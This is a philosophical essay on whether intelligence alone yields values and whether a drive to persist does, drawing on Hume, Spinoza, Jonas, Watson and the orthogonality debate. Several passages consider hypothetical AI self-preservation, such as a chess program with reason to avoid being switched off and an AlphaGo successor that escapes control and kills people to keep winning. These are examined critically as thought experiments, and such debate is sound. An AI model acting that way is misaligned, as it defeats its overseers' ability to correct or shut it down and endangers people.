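# Whether Values Require More Than Intelligence, and Whether a Drive to Persist Would Produce Them

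## What intelligence, a drive to persist and a value are

A value is something an agent treats as worth caring about, such as honesty, a friend, a craft or the survival of a forest. Philosophers have long disagreed about where values come from. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza based his ethics on the idea that each thing strives to go on existing. In the eighteenth, David Hume held that we use reason to establish facts and find means to our aims, but never get the aims themselves from reason. In the twentieth, Hans Jonas traced value to the living organism, which has to keep working to stay alive. The dispute now also concerns machines that learn and plan but are not obviously alive.

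The dispute contains two questions. The first is whether intelligence is enough for having values, so that anything intelligent enough would come to care about something. The second is whether a drive to stay in existence is enough for values, necessary for them, or neither. Answering one question does not settle the other, though people often treat a "no" to one as a "yes" to the other. If intelligence is not enough, the missing ingredient might be feeling, upbringing or a goal that somebody installed, rather than a drive to persist. If intelligence is enough, a drive to persist might still produce values independently, in creatures with very little intelligence.

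Loose use of the word "values" makes these questions harder to answer. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The 79% figure is uncertain, since the readers agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined the word. Treating values as preferences settles in advance whether values require more than intelligence, because if a value is just a preference, then anything that chooses consistently has values.

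### Intelligence, drives, needs and ends

Intelligence is the capacity to learn, to predict and to find effective means to given ends. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) likewise separates intelligence, which accomplishes goals, from motivation, which sets them and measures progress. Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, objects that good results alone prove little, since a homeowner can get rich from rising prices without any insight, and a student can solve a problem by blindly following a procedure. Requiring the agent to learn and predict answers part of this objection. Guan's own remedy is to build adaptable motivations into the definition of intelligence. Intelligent agents would then have motives by definition, so a definition without motivations is better for asking whether intelligence brings values with it.

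A thermostat has almost no intelligence. It switches the heater on below a set temperature and off above it, and it learns nothing. It looks a little like a creature with a purpose because it keeps the room's temperature steady, but it does nothing to keep itself running. When its battery runs low, it goes on switching the heater until the battery dies.

A drive to persist is a system's tendency to act so as to keep itself in existence, whether or not it represents that as a goal. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is an example. It swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how rotation in one direction produces a roughly straight run, while rotation in the other makes the cell tumble and face a new, more or less random direction. A signalling system inside the cell compares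 the present concentration of an attractant with the concentration a moment ago, and the cell runs if the concentration is rising and tumbles otherwise. The cell therefore drifts up the gradient towards food, although nothing in it represents where the food is or what it is to be fed.

A drive differs from a need, which is whatever a system cannot go on without. A car engine needs oil but does nothing to get it. Conversely, a bacterium can be drawn to a chemical it has no use for. Adler, Hazelbauer and Dahl (1973), in *Chemotaxis Toward Sugars in Escherichia coli*, tested a range of sugars and related chemicals and found D-fucose among the most effective attractants. Fucose resembles the sugar galactose, but *Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium*, a study of a related bacterium, describes it as an analogue that the cell cannot metabolize. Julius Adler had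 already concluded in 1969, from evidence of this kind, that *E. coli* responds to the chemical itself rather than to its benefit.

That conclusion doesn't hold for all bacteria, or perhaps even for all of *E. coli*'s behaviour. Egbert and his colleagues report that *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to analogues it cannot metabolize, and that blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cell from responding to that attractant but not to others. Later researchers also saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, which Adler had found to be a food that did not attract it. So evolution seems to have linked drives to needs more closely in some microbes than in others.

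A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, and it requires neither a need nor any concern for one's own existence. A chess program prefers, in this thin sense, a move that mates over one that loses the queen. Winning is its final end, which it seeks for its own sake. Capturing a rook is an instrumental end, which it seeks because rooks help it win, and it will give up a rook when a sacrifice wins faster. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) offers a test for people, by which we value a thing only instrumentally if we would give it up without a sense of loss once the same goods became available some other way.

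*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that a chess player with no purpose except winning would have reason not to be turned off during the game. But staying on would be only a means to winning, so the reason would end with the game, whereas a bacterium has no such point at which it can stop. The same paper adds that not every AI system will try to protect itself. An ordinary chess program won't, because it considers only positions on the board, not whether it will be switched off. Making it more intelligent need not change its goal, if Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

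### Wanting and valuing

A smoker can have intelligence, a stable preference for smoking and some skill in pursuing that end, without valuing it. He works out which shop is still open, walks there in the rain, and chooses to smoke every day. But he sees nothing good in smoking and would gladly take a pill that ended the craving.

The classic account of the difference between wanting and valuing comes from Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Another is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. Watson argues that these people give the act no value at all, rather than a small positive value that other considerations outweigh. In milder cases, a person values what he wants but wants it more strongly than he values it.

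Watson describes two systems in an agent. The *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move the agent to act. The *valuational system* is the set that, together with the agent's factual beliefs, yields judgements of the form "all things considered, the thing for me to do is this". The two must overlap a good deal, because we would stop believing that someone held a value if it never inclined them to do anything. But a person can be moved to act against his own judgement of what to do, and he is then, in a recognisable way, not free, even though he is doing what he wants.

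Watson distinguishes a value from a mere want by the source of the want and its role among the agent's other ends, not by its content. For example, a person may want to eat because they are hungry, want to be well nourished, or enjoy eating. Even a complete list of the things a system pursues would therefore not show whether it values any of them.

Watson's mention of tobacco contrasts with the smoker above. He has in mind someone for whom a cigarette completes a fine meal, and who therefore does value smoking, in a way that a person without the craving can hardly understand. Values can develop from appetites. If hunger exists because bodies need food, and dining matters to people partly because they get hungry, then a bodily drive partly explains a value without being one.

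Kubala quotes Watson conceding in 1987 that his earlier paper had conflated valuing a thing with judging it good, because a person can judge a thing good and remain unmoved. Plenty of people think the Icelandic sagas are valuable and have no wish to read them. Kubala argues that a person can also value something without judging it good. His imaginary Rafael thinks professional football is worthless. While in Munich during the 2008 European championship, Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs, learns about the players, and is disappointed when Germany loses the final. His disappointment seems fitting to him, but he still doesn't think football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala thinks Rafael values football anyway, because he meets three conditions: he is emotionally open to it, he experiences those emotions as appropriate, and he treats facts about football as reasons for doing things.

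Whoever is right about Rafael, the reluctant smoker doesn't value smoking, because he neither judges it good nor experiences his craving as appropriate. So valuing something can mean treating it as worth caring about, without requiring a considered judgment that it is good. Treating it this way includes being guided by it and judging one's other wants by it.

A *value system* is a set of values that the agent ranks, applies across situations and keeps over time. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes structured hierarchies of priorities that guide decisions. Someone may value honesty and kindness but not know which should give way when a friend shows her a bad manuscript. She has two values but not yet a value system. Most of us are in her position more often than we admit, and Watson himself calls the idea that most people have coherent life-plans "something of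 a fiction".

### What persists

A "drive to persist" could be a drive to preserve a body, a pattern, a memory, a lineage or a character. A chess club, for example, might have a program that plays reckless attacking chess and stores every game it has played. When the computer starts to fail, a technician copies the program exactly onto a new one and scraps the old, so the pattern outlasts the body. The copy turns out to have lost the stored games, so the memory is gone too. Years later an engineer trains a successor from the copy, which continues the lineage but loses the character, because the successor plays cautious, defensive chess. Whether the program survived depends on which of the five is meant.

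The consequences of a drive to persist depend on what is supposed to persist. A program that only has to win a game needs something to keep making its moves, but an exact copy would do as well as the original. Its reason for avoiding being switched off is therefore no reason to protect a particular machine. In biology, preserving the body usually also preserves the lineage, so the two are easy to treat as one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) attributes to living things a single inner drive towards survival, growth and reproduction. However, a parent that dies defending its young serves the lineage at the expense of the body.

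*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists stable goals and a stable personality among the features that would lead people to recognise a digital system as a persisting individual. If persisting means keeping these features, then a drive to persist is partly a drive to keep the goals an agent already has. Such a drive could hardly explain how the agent got its first goals.

### Three claims about survival and value

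People who say that values come from survival may mean any of three things. The *causal claim* is that a drive to persist produces values. The *constitutive claim* is that having values consists in having one's existence at stake, or at least requires it. The *justificatory claim* is that a value is worth holding because it serves survival.

Heylighen makes both the causal and the constitutive claim. He argues that natural selection gave organisms internal checks, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and that more abstract human values developed on top of these. Evidence about evolution bears on this causal claim. He also denies that present AI systems have "inherent values", because they lack autopoiesis (the continual production by a living system of its own parts) and precariousness (the condition of ceasing to exist if one's own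 activity stops). This is a constitutive claim, and evolutionary history cannot establish it, because that history leaves open whether something else might have values by another route. Heylighen also defines values in general as systematic preferences and allows that language models have acquired preferences. By his own definition, those would seem to be values of a sort, so his denial depends entirely on the word "inherent".

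Each claim can be true while the other two are false. The causal claim, for example, could be true of a girl who practises the piano because her parents pay her and who loves music by the time she is twenty. The money caused her to love music, but loving music does not consist in being paid, and many people come to love it without being paid. The money also isn't what makes music worth loving. Similarly, a drive to persist might have caused us to value things without being what valuing consists in, a requirement for it, or what makes those things worth valuing.

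The constitutive claim can be explained by analogy with courage. Nobody can be brave without something to fear, but danger doesn't produce bravery or make a rescue worth attempting. Having one's existence at stake could be a condition of valuing in the same way, while upbringing supplied the actual values and something other than survival made them good. On this weaker version of the claim, a bacterium may have everything at stake and value nothing. The stronger version, that valuing *consists in* having something at stake, would make the bacterium a valuer. This conflicts with Watson's view that animals, "or so we normally think", have no evaluational system.

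Suppose a village boils its drinking water because its religion regards raw water as impure. The rule keeps people alive, and perhaps it is worth keeping for that reason. But the rule did not come from a drive to survive, and a villager who could not die might hold it just as sincerely.

The justificatory claim is tempting partly because the justification of values seems to need a stopping point. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues against Watson that, without persuasive reasons for holding the values by which we judge our desires, he has only moved the regress from the desires to the values. "Because it keeps us alive" seems to end the regress, but whether it does depends on the difference between what people love and what deserves love. Franz Brentano put that difference at the centre of his theory of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude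 Theories of Value* quotes his description of the good as "that which is worthy of love". A history of how we came to love something leaves open whether it is worthy of love. Heylighen traces the human appetite for domination to the same natural selection, yet few people would think that this origin makes domination any better.

Having a drive to persist is different from having something at stake. A candle flame has its existence at stake, because it goes out when the wax is gone, but it has no drive to persist and does nothing to find more wax. An indestructible being that flinched from every blow would have the drive with nothing at stake. An argument about drives therefore does not automatically apply to stakes, or vice versa.

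### Having, keeping and revising a value

Having a value requires keeping it for some time. If a man leaves a funeral sincerely resolved to be kinder, acts on it for a month, and then forgets, it seems right to say that he had the value and failed to keep it. If his resolve had lasted ten minutes, we might doubt that he had the value at all. Watson describes desires that affect a person's judgement only while they last, so that before and after, the person would deny that the thing was worth pursuing. He admits that such cases make it hard to say what someone's values are.

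*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes that a value-like disposition should shape perception, planning and action even when the situation changes superficially, and should persist when no immediate approval is available. This looks like a sensible test of whether an agent has a value now, but it provides little evidence that the agent will still have it next year. A disposition that meets every criterion today could be lost by then because the agent forgot it or somebody altered the agent.

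Revising a value also differs from losing one. Suppose an angler cares about not hurting animals but believes that fish feel nothing. He then comes to think that they do feel pain, and after some resistance he counts fish among the creatures he ought not to hurt. He has changed his values for a reason, and that reason came from something he already cared about and still does. Watson thinks a person can only ever disown one set of ends from the standpoint of another set that he does not disown. If the angler's concern for animals had merely faded, his values might also have changed, but he would have had no reason to give for the change.

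## Whether intelligence alone could give an agent values

### Hume's argument about reason and motive

The angler who came to believe he ought not to hurt fish had learned a fact, which changed his conduct because he already cared about animals. David Hume thought all reasoning about what to do works this way. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He thought reason alone cannot even restrain a passion, meaning any desire, aversion or emotion.

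His argument covers two kinds of reasoning. Mathematics deals with relations between ideas, and it affects conduct only when it serves some practical purpose, as when a merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle a debt. Reasoning from experience tells us what causes what. A man who dreads being burned will also avoid whatever he thinks might start a fire, so reasoning extends his aversion from the burn to its causes. But the impulse comes from the prospect of pain, and reasoning only directs it. If he cared about neither the causes nor the effects, it would not matter to him how they were connected.

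Hume also argued that passions cannot be true or false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. Being angry no more represents something than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He concluded that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a mistake about whether its object exists or how to get it. A man who made no such mistake could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without being unreasonable.

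Hume argues that people think reason alone can motivate us because some passions are so calm that we mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, kindness to children and the love of life. He treats the love of life as one instinct among several, so his argument doesn't support the idea that our other concerns come from a drive to persist.

Later philosophers restate the argument in terms of direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. Someone who believes that a shop is open should give up that belief on finding the door locked, but she may still want the shop to be open. If no mental state can have both directions of fit, then no belief can also function as a desire. Hume's opponents reply that one state could have both if each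 direction applied to a different proposition. For instance, a virtuous person might believe that a famine ought to end and, in the same state of mind, desire that it end.

They also describe people who seem to act on belief alone, such as a woman who enrols in law school because she wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. Hume's defenders say that some other desire led her to enrol, perhaps to please her parents. Each side can redescribe the other's cases, and the dispute may depend on larger theories of what an agent is.

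### The orthogonality thesis

Hume was writing about human beings, but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a claim about possible agents in general. He holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His main reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. If a machine's only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, greater intelligence would just make it better at counting them.

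If Hume is right, the thesis is easier to defend, because a belief could give an agent a new motive only in combination with a desire. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate on their own. An agent might hold such beliefs but have standing desires strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or it might be built so differently from a human mind that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires, but still steered towards a goal.

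He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals. A goal may also have to connect with a system's decision-making before it counts as the system's own, which takes processing power. A mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The first two exceptions mean that having certain goals takes some intelligence, but they don't mean that intelligence supplies a goal.

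The thesis doesn't settle whether intelligence alone could give an agent values, because all of Bostrom's imaginary agents already have a final goal. Intelligence might bring some goal with it without determining which one, just as a child who grows up among people will learn some language, but growing up doesn't determine whether it will be Finnish or Tamil. To rule out this possibility, one has to consider an intelligent agent with no goal.

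### A reasoner that is indifferent to every outcome

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon trace the usual account of instrumental intelligence to decision theory. As Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain, that theory tells a rational agent to maximise expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

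EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* stands for each possible state of the world in turn, P(s) is the probability of that state, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in that state.

Suppose a woman working late in an office smells smoke and puts the chance of a fire at 20 per cent. Staying has a utility of 10 for her if there is no fire, because she will finish her work, and −100 if there is one. Leaving has a utility of 8 either way. Before deciding, she could also ring the porter and find out for certain whether there is a fire, without reducing any of these utilities. An indifferent reasoner in the same office gives every outcome the same utility, say 5.

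| | The woman | The indifferent reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 8 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 |
| Ring the porter, then choose | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 |
| Value of the information | 9.6 − 8 = 1.6 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

The woman should ring the porter, or leave if she can't reach him. For the indifferent reasoner, every act has the same expected utility, whatever the particular numbers. If U has the same value *c* for every outcome, then EU(a) = c × Σ P(s), which is *c* for every act because the probabilities add up to 1. The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of the best act after learning it, minus the expected utility of the best act without it. For this reasoner, that is *c* − *c*, or zero, whatever the information is.

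More intelligence would not help. The reasoner would have more accurate probabilities and more acts to choose from, perhaps including a clever way to put out the fire, but it would still multiply every probability by 5. It would have no reason to save itself, because burning is also worth 5.

A machine with no reason to prefer one act to another could still do any of them. Its designer might have it break ties by taking the first option on its list. Whether it left a burning building would then depend on the order in which somebody had typed the options.

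The example assumes that the utilities cover everything that could matter to the reasoner, including events in its own mind. If it enjoyed finding things out, ringing the porter would be worth more than 5, and it would no longer be indifferent. A system might also learn automatically, without any reason to, as people pick up advertising jingles they would rather not know. Most importantly, the example assumes that nothing the reasoner learns could change its utilities. Hume's opponents deny this, so the example illustrates his view but doesn't prove it.

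One might also doubt that the indifferent reasoner is intelligent. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents*, criticise a standard definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it takes the goals for granted. They argue that setting a goal breaks a symmetry by giving the agent a particular perspective on its surroundings, and that the agent can operate intelligently only from such a perspective. They would extend the word "intelligence" to the process by which goals form. Like Guan's definition, this would settle by definition whether intelligence alone could give an agent values. On the standard definition, intelligence is a capacity, which an agent can have without using it. A locksmith on holiday can still open locks, and the indifferent reasoner would be good at pursuing a goal if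 somebody gave it one.

### Whether an intelligent agent would discover what is good

Rationalists in this debate think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and be motivated to pursue it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie found a strong form of this view in Plato, whose philosopher-kings can safely hold unlimited power because anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the related view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation to act on it.

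In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the rationalist needs three separate claims. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and whoever learns them must be compelled to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström calls the combination a "tall order" but doesn't rule it out.

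The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers reject, apparently without exception, Plato's claim that moral knowledge ordinarily overrides every other motive. Many do accept motivational internalism, the weaker view that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without being moved at least a little to do it. A machine with one consuming goal could have a slight inclination towards the good and never act on it, as in Bostrom's case of overriding desires. The indifferent reasoner has no other motives to outweigh the inclination, so even a slight one would be enough to make it act. The rationalist reply is therefore more promising for an agent with no goals than for one with bad goals.

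The indifferent reasoner would still have to discover the moral truth, and it has no reason to look for it. But suppose someone gives it excellent arguments that leaving people to die in the fire would be wrong. Could it accept the conclusion and remain unmoved?

Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Externalists think that moral judgements motivate only people who have some suitable desire, so they accept that amoralists are possible. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite everyday examples such as psychopaths and people with depression. Internalists answer that depression can suppress a motive that a moral judgement would otherwise bring. If a person is neither ill nor weak-willed and still feels no motivation, they say that he has not really made the judgement. On their view, he uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong, as an unrepentant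 criminal does when he tells the judge that he knows he did wrong because he hopes for a shorter sentence.

Internalists support their view by pointing out that people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. If someone who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Externalists reply that she wanted all along to do what is right, and that this desire, combined with her new judgement, explains why she stops. Observing ordinary people probably cannot settle the matter, because most of them both make moral judgements and want to do what is right.

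The internalist answer also creates a difficulty for the rationalist. If the unmoved person has not really judged the act wrong, then judging an act wrong takes more than knowing which acts people condemn, why they condemn them and which arguments would change their minds. The indifferent reasoner could know all of this and use it to predict what people will say about the fire. To make a sincere moral judgement, it would also need whatever makes the rest of us care, and the rationalist would have to show that intelligence supplies that. Bostrom suggests that it might not, because an agent could reason impeccably about means and still lack some other faculty needed to fully understand moral facts.

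Derek Parfit's example of Future-Tuesday-Indifference, which Bostrom quotes, raises a similar problem without involving morality. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about it in advance. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday.

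Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man predicts correctly, since he knows how much Tuesday will hurt and that he will mind the pain when it comes. A rationalist may say he has missed the fact that the day of the week is no reason to disregard a pain. But he could be able to recite Parfit's argument without accepting it, and accepting it would not improve his forecasts or his plans for getting what he now wants.

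Greater intelligence might even make his situation worse, by making him better at undermining his own plans. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that he regrets having scheduled the operation. Street observes that his earlier and later selves then work against each other. On Monday he might pay a large deposit to stop himself from cancelling, and on Tuesday he would look for a way round it.

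Parfit's example shows that intelligence need not correct a strange pattern of concern, but it leaves open whether intelligence could produce concern where there was none. The man in the example already cares about pain on every day except Tuesday, and he cares about pain on a Tuesday once that Tuesday arrives.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon think that a common argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The first premise concerns general intelligence, an ability like ours in nearly every domain but much greater, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. Müller and Cannon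 accept each premise in its own sense but deny that together they make a valid argument. Human beings can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a being that greatly surpassed us in every domain could presumably do so too.

Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they also assume it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a machine that can think beyond the game about its power supply couldn't also think about whether to play.

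Häggström replies that it can think about this, but that doing so would rarely change its goal. A machine that exists to make paperclips might ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Likewise, the Go program can consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal. If "better" means more wins at Go, the claim is false, and an intelligent machine should reject it as it would any other false claim. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a final goal can stay fixed as intelligence grows, which a rationalist would deny.

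Whichever side is right about these machines, reflection doesn't seem to help the indifferent reasoner. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict. In their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess because she cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game, and a general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war. The indifferent reasoner has no goals that could conflict. On Häggström's account, it also has nothing to judge a new goal by, since staying indifferent and becoming devoted to ecosystems would both be worth 5. It would have no reason to acquire a goal or to resist having one installed.

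Whether intelligence includes good judgement about ends depends on the definition of intelligence. A more informative question is whether an agent that cared about nothing could be skilled at finding means to ends in a complicated world.

### Telling what is relevant

Heylighen argues that intelligence alone could not give an agent values, because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. He describes this as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant to a decision. Someone making a cup of tea could in principle consider the colour of the kettle, the phase of the moon and what the neighbours will do if the spoon falls on the floor. She ignores nearly all of this without deciding to, and a machine would also need some way of ignoring it.

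Heylighen illustrates the size of the problem with a chess calculation from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues. A player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. Two turns allow 30 × 30, or 900, sequences, and three allow 27,000. The whole game allows 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could go through them all, and outside chess there is no fixed list of moves.

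Heylighen thinks that values solve the problem by acting as filters. An animal's senses already pick out dangers and opportunities, so it doesn't have to build a neutral picture of its surroundings and then work out which parts matter. Knowledge and values evolved together in living things, and he concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently "value-laden". He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis. A machine that tried to judge everything by a single goal, such as making paperclips, would never finish its calculations. It would have to list every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, then every remedy for each, and then every way the remedies might interfere with one another. For instance, replacing wooden beams with metal ones solves the termite problem but introduces rust.

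The chess figure proves less than it seems to, because it only rules out examining every possible game, which good chess programs don't do. A program can learn from earlier games which positions tend to lead to a win, and then look further only at moves that lead to them. Müller and Cannon count AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as already superintelligent within its games. It uses experience and a single goal to choose which moves to examine, and needs no wider set of values.

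Heylighen grants that rules of thumb can work within one kind of problem but doubts that they carry over to others. He thinks the only general method is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly moving to whichever nearby option looks better and backtracking from dead ends. This requires judging each step, not just the final result. But an agent might learn to judge steps by predicting which ones lead to its goal, whatever that goal is. Bostrom's sand-counter would have to notice tides and storms but could ignore most of what interests people, and the frame problem doesn't prevent it from having its own way of filtering out what is irrelevant.

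The disagreement is also partly about what the orthogonality thesis claims. Heylighen calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic in biology and in practice, whereas Bostrom claims only that almost any combination of the two is possible in principle. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people switch between this claim and a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Heylighen's argument could cast doubt on a stronger claim about which minds we are likely to meet without affecting Bostrom's claim.

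His argument also does not show that intelligence produces values. On his account, evolution gave organisms both, and language models absorbed both from human writing. Intelligence and values could therefore come from the same source without either producing the other.

The need to judge what is relevant gives more support to the idea that intelligence presupposes values, or at least ends, than to the idea that it produces them. Things are relevant only to some question or purpose. Rain, for example, is relevant to a picnic but not to an indoor game of chess. An agent therefore needs a purpose before it can pick out what is relevant, and an indifferent reasoner in an open world would not know what to think about first. It might still have the capacity for intelligence, but it would have no way to begin using it. If so, any agent that we see acting intelligently has some end, whether its own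 or somebody else's. That end had to exist before the agent could use its intelligence, so intelligence cannot be its original source.

An end of this kind may fall well short of being a value, unless any systematic preference counts as one, as it does for Heylighen. For example, a research assistant who thinks astrology is nonsense can still search a large library and pick out the six books an astrologer needs. She can sort books well by the astrologer's interests without seeing anything worthwhile in them.

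Heylighen's own description of language models is similar. He calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. A model avoids searching through them by predicting which words would plausibly come next, and it takes its goals from its users. He thinks the values of the people who wrote the training texts guide these predictions. But a system can narrow its options according to what people value without valuing anything itself.

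The argument from relevance shows that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what bears on its ends, but not that the agent cares about those ends. The research assistant cares at least about her wages, since she would stop sorting books if nobody paid her. But a chess program sorts good moves from bad ones without wanting anything.

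## Whether having to keep oneself alive makes things good or bad for a being

Several philosophers think things can be good or bad for a being because it has to keep itself alive. On their view, food can be good for a bacterium because the bacterium will starve if it swims the wrong way for long enough, while nothing is good or bad for a chess program, which is no worse off after losing and can start another game. If they are right, intelligence alone is not enough to make things good or bad for a being.

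### Spinoza's conatus

Spinoza, in his *Ethics* (1677), tried to prove that each thing strives to go on existing. He took it as self-evident that only an external cause can destroy a thing, because a thing's definition states what it is and includes nothing that would destroy it. He inferred that each thing is opposed to whatever could end its existence, and so "endeavours to persist in its own being". He called this endeavour *conatus* and identified it with the thing's actual essence, which means that a thing's striving to persist is what makes it the thing it is.

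Spinoza called the endeavour to persist "appetite" when it involves both mind and body, and "desire" when we are conscious of it. He held that "we deem a thing to be good, because we strive for it", which reverses the usual explanation that we strive for things because we judge them good. On this account, a thirsty man calls water good because he is thirsty.

The reluctant smoker looks like a counterexample to Spinoza's claim that our judgements of good come from our strivings, since he strives for cigarettes every day and sees nothing good in them. Spinoza wrote that contrary emotions often make us "see the better and follow the worse". He could say that the smoker has another striving, perhaps to breathe easily, and condemns his craving from that point of view. This answer preserves the claim but doesn't explain why the smoker sides with one striving against the other.

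Spinoza's proof has a larger gap, because even if nothing inside a stone could destroy it, the stone might do nothing to resist a hammer. His conclusion is also too general to explain what is special about living things, because he attributes conatus to everything, including stones. He thought a thing would last indefinitely if nothing outside interfered with it. That is roughly true of a stone, but a bacterium left alone without food uses up its reserves and dies.

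### Jonas on torpedoes and organisms

Hans Jonas centred his philosophy of life on this need for activity. In 1953 he published a critique of cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines control themselves through feedback. Some of its founders had proposed that a machine has a purpose if feedback steers it towards a goal. One of their examples was a torpedo that detects its target and keeps correcting its course.

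Jonas replied that a torpedo has no goal of its own, so when it misses a ship, only the navy's goal goes unmet. Hitting the ship would not have benefited the torpedo either, because the explosion would have destroyed it. An organism, in contrast, has to keep acting to exist, so its activity serves the organism itself.

Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, trace a similar distinction to Immanuel Kant. Kant rejected explanations on which one natural thing exists for the use of another, such as the idea that God made rivers so that people could sail on them. He thought organisms have a different, inward kind of purpose, because each part exists by means of the others and for their sake, as when a tree's roots supply its leaves with water and the leaves supply the roots with sugar. But Kant held that this may only be how humans have to think about organisms, whereas Jonas believed that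 organisms really do have this kind of purpose.

Jonas's main evidence was metabolism, the continual exchange of matter by which an organism keeps itself going. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping the same material, an organism remains the same organism by replacing its material, and it dies if the replacement stops for good. Jonas concluded that mortality was the "narrow door" through which value entered a previously indifferent universe.

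### The argument in four premises

The modern argument that descends from Jonas has four premises:

1. An organism exists through its own activity.
2. That activity can fail.
3. Conditions can therefore be better or worse for the organism.
4. What is better or worse for the organism is a value for it.

A bacterium exists through its own activity in a fairly literal sense. It makes the enzymes that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. But a candle flame also helps keep itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns. A hurricane's winds pick up moisture from a warm sea, and the moisture releases heat as it condenses, which drives the winds.

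Heylighen says that an organism has an internal drive, whereas an outside force, such as gravity or the sun's energy, drives a river, a flame or a hurricane. But a bacterium also depends on energy from outside. The clearer difference is that a bacterium, unlike a flame, can look for more energy when its supply runs low.

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock to recharge when its battery is low, but its existence does not depend on its own activity. A factory made its wheels and casing, and they remain when the motor stops. If the battery runs out under a sofa, the robot can sit there for a month and resume cleaning after somebody puts it back on the dock.

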